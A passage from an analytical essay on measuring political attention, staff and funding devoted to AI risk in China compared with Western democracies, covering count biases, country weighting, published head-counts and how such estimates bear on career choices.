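That accuracy might not last. If Beijing put twice as many documents online, the search could find 2 units of real attention and 6 of false matches. The measured world total would rise to 14, and neglectedness would seem to fall by 29%, even though actual attention to the risk had not increased.

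A correct total can also conceal errors in every country. Suppose statements that take little effort inflate the democracies' score from 6 to 9.6, while missing records reduce China's from 4 to 0.4. The total is still 10, but China's measured share has fallen from 40% to 4%.

Biases in the same direction compound. If China publishes records of half of its political attention to AI risk, and English sources cover half of those records, an analyst who reads only English will find a quarter of the total. Nobody knows the size of most of these errors, so we have no reason to expect the upward and downward ones to balance. Missing a constant share of attention doesn't distort the percentage change within a country over time, but only if false matches are rare.

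### Choosing country weights

Weights matter when an analyst averages levels of attention, such as shares of an agenda, instead of adding totals. In the table below, the level is set at 6 in each democracy and 4 in China, and the weights add up to 100%.

| Weighting | Democracies : China | True average | Error from the legislative count | Error from the keyword count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for two groups | 50 : 50 | 5.0 | 1.56 times too high | 44% too low |
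| Equal for the US, UK, EU and China | 75 : 25 | 5.5 | 1.20 times too high | 27% too low |
| By population of those four | 40 : 60 | 4.8 | 1.82 times too high | 50% too low |
| By share of frontier AI (illustrative) | 80 : 20 | 5.6 | 1.15 times too high | 22% too low |

The errors in measuring China are the same in every row, but they affect the global figure more when China has a larger weight.

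Even equal weights depend on a judgment about what counts as one unit. China gets half the weight in a comparison of two groups and a quarter in a comparison of four political systems. In an equal average of the 75 legislatures in the AI Index, it would get 1.3%.

Population weights suit the question of how many people live under governments that take the risk seriously, but they depend on which countries are included. China has about 60% of the combined population of the four systems in the table, but adding India would bring China's share below 40%.

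A weight based on frontier AI, the most capable systems, seems best for loss of control, because that danger is likely to begin with the developers of those systems. There appears to be no agreed figure for each country's share, so the 80:20 split above is only an illustration. Weighting countries by the location of their data centres would assign some Chinese development to other countries. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that China's frontier training still relies largely on foreign chips that developers reach through offshore partners.

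Countries could also be weighted by something other than capability. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete along other lines of progress. A weight based on the best model would probably favour the United States more than one based on how many people use each country's models. Usage may matter more for misuse, since anyone can download an open-weight model and run it far from where its developer trained it.

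### What published estimates say about China

Most published estimates of how neglected AI risk is count people or money, not political attention. The most detailed head-count is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other work. Five of the organisations in its tables are based in China:

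| Organisation | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence | 12 |
| Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University | 10 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | 10 |
| Concordia AI | 8 |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | 5 |

Together they have 45 people, or about 4% of the world total. McAleese says each figure is an intuitive guess based on an organisation's team page, its output and LinkedIn, which no longer runs a service for mainland China. The tables leave out the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They include the EU's AI Office and the US Commerce Department's testing centre but not CAICT or the standards committee TC260, which do some of the same work in China.

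McAleese's technical table has one Chinese group, but Concordia AI counts many more. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia's July 2026 study identified 28 key Chinese groups working on frontier AI safety, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each of the 28 groups has the equivalent of 10 full-time researchers, McAleese's guess for Yang's group, and that Yang's group is one of them. The other 27 would add 270 people:

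- The world total would rise from 1,100 to 1,370, so global neglectedness would fall by about 20%.
- China's total would rise from 45 to 315, so neglectedness in China would fall to a seventh of the original estimate.

The figure of 10 could easily be too high, because many people in university groups spend only part of their time on safety. The two counts are also almost a year apart, and Chinese output grew quickly in between. Concordia AI counted about 36 frontier safety papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

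McAleese's count of technical researchers is probably too low outside China as well. A commenter noticed that the revised figures for earlier years were consistently higher, which could mean that McAleese keeps finding people who had already worked in the field for years. The commenter therefore suggested that the true number of technical researchers could be 50–100% higher than the estimate of about 600, or 900–1,200. Adding the 500 people in other work would bring the total to 1,400–1,700.

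80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* cites the figure of 1,100 as a possible undercount, because it includes only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, also from 80,000 Hours, compares this estimate with the number of employees at the environmental charity Nature Conservancy (3,000–4,000) and the World Health Organization (more than 8,000).

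Missing a few hundred people in China would make little difference when comparing the number of people who work on AI risk with the number who work on other problems. If the worldwide count were 3,000, adding 300 missed people would raise it by 10%, and far more people would still work on the environment or public health. The worldwide figure is therefore adequate for comparing AI risk with other problems but of little use for comparing China with the United States.

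80,000 Hours deals with China separately in *China-related AI safety and governance*. It guesses that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance and that fewer than 10% of those are trying to improve coordination between China and the West. A footnote bases the 10% on GovAI and the Partnership on AI, where three of 60 staff were working on topics related to China in October 2021.

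Three out of 60 is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 14%, or 10 to 140 people when applied to 1,000. The interval reflects only chance, not the choice of organisations. Both were Western, so the sample could not include people working on coordination from inside China. The count is also out of date. It is from 2021, although the page also discusses China's 2025 safety framework. By September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was covering version 3.0 of that framework.

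Funding estimates cover China even less completely. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* focuses on effective altruist funders and leading AI laboratories. The more recent *AI safety funder bulletin* covers Western funders such as Longview, which directed more than $60 million in 2025, and its author does not know the total of non-public grants. EconoTimes found no figure for AI safety funding in China. Donors there gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but the survey that reported this total doesn't separate AI safety from other science.

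Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that China's independent AI safety researchers have "basically no money". That may be true, but most of the groups Concordia AI identified are at universities, which have their own budgets. An analyst who counted only philanthropic grants would conclude that almost nobody in China pays for AI safety research.

| Estimate | Main biases in its treatment of China | Likely effect on neglectedness in China |
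|---|---|---|
| McAleese's head-count | Missing records, unequal openness, English-language sources | Too high |
| 80,000 Hours' worldwide figure | No separate figure for China | Unknown |
| 80,000 Hours' coordination estimate | Missing records, English-language sources, old data | Probably too high |
| Funders' lists | Missing records on state and university money | Too high |

All the errors with a known direction make AI risk look more neglected in China than it is. The global estimates count staff and grants instead of documents, so repeated Party phrases and statements that commit a government to little barely affect them. Adding a measure of political attention would let such language inflate apparent attention, and would also count some work twice. McAleese's total already includes 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute and 50 at the EU's AI Office, whose jobs exist because Britain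 and the EU paid attention to AI.

### Deciding where to work

Even an accurate global average can mislead someone who is choosing where to work. In the hypothetical case, the democracies have 6 units of attention and China has 4. If they had 9.9 and 0.1 instead, the total would still be 10, but adding the same small amount of attention to each would produce a proportional increase 99 times as large in China. Attention in one country is also a poor substitute for attention in another, because neither Congress nor TC260 can oversee laboratories in the other's country.

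What a person can add depends on access as well as need. Suppose a British policy researcher could add 0.1 units of attention in the democracies but only 0.01 in China:

| Place | True increase | Increase according to the legislative count |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 0.1 ÷ 6 = 1.7% | 0.1 ÷ 6 = 1.7% |
| China | 0.01 ÷ 4 = 0.25% | 0.01 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5% |

The researcher would have nearly seven times the proportional effect by working on the democracies. The legislative count makes China look like the better choice, so here the measurement error leads to the wrong decision.

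Even if political attention to AI risk is low in China, outsiders may struggle to raise it because many people have limited access to the country. 80,000 Hours says that citizenship matters most for work close to the Chinese government, and that ties to China can make it harder to get a security clearance in the United States. Studying abroad for more than six months may also disqualify Chinese citizens from certain public-sector jobs. Foreign donors face restrictions too. EconoTimes reports that a foreign nonprofit has to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, whose bank account must handle the money for temporary projects.

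More attention may also fail to change policy. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that AI was a major subject at the Washington summit of September 2026, but neither side agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Yet a meeting between the two presidents would score about as high as possible on most measures of political attention.

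One explanation, from Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, is that leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through. If that is right, hiring people who can test a model might achieve more than persuading a president to mention the risk again. But leaders also decide whether agencies get those people, so in a country whose top leadership has never taken up the subject, that inattention could still be the main obstacle.

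### Reporting an estimate as a range

Analysts can show these uncertainties by reporting a range. In the hypothetical case, the legislative count is 6 units for the democracies and 0.4 for China. An analyst who thinks China's capture rate is between 5% and 50% would estimate China's true attention at 0.8 to 8 units, the world total at 6.8 to 14, and neglectedness at 0.071 to 0.147. The true value of 0.1 falls within this range, while the uncorrected figure of 0.156 is above it.

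An earlier head-count, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, put the number working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe at about 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000.

A short checklist for such estimates:

1. Define the risk and give the date of the underlying data, which may be much older than the page.
2. Show each country's figure before the total, and write "unknown" instead of zero where there are no usable records.
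3. Give a low and a high capture rate for each country, with reasons, and estimate false matches by reading a sample in the original language.
4. Count a decision once, however many bodies repeat it.
5. Calculate the global figure with at least two sets of weights.
6. State whether the best place to work changes within the range. If it does, investigate the country responsible before refining the global total.
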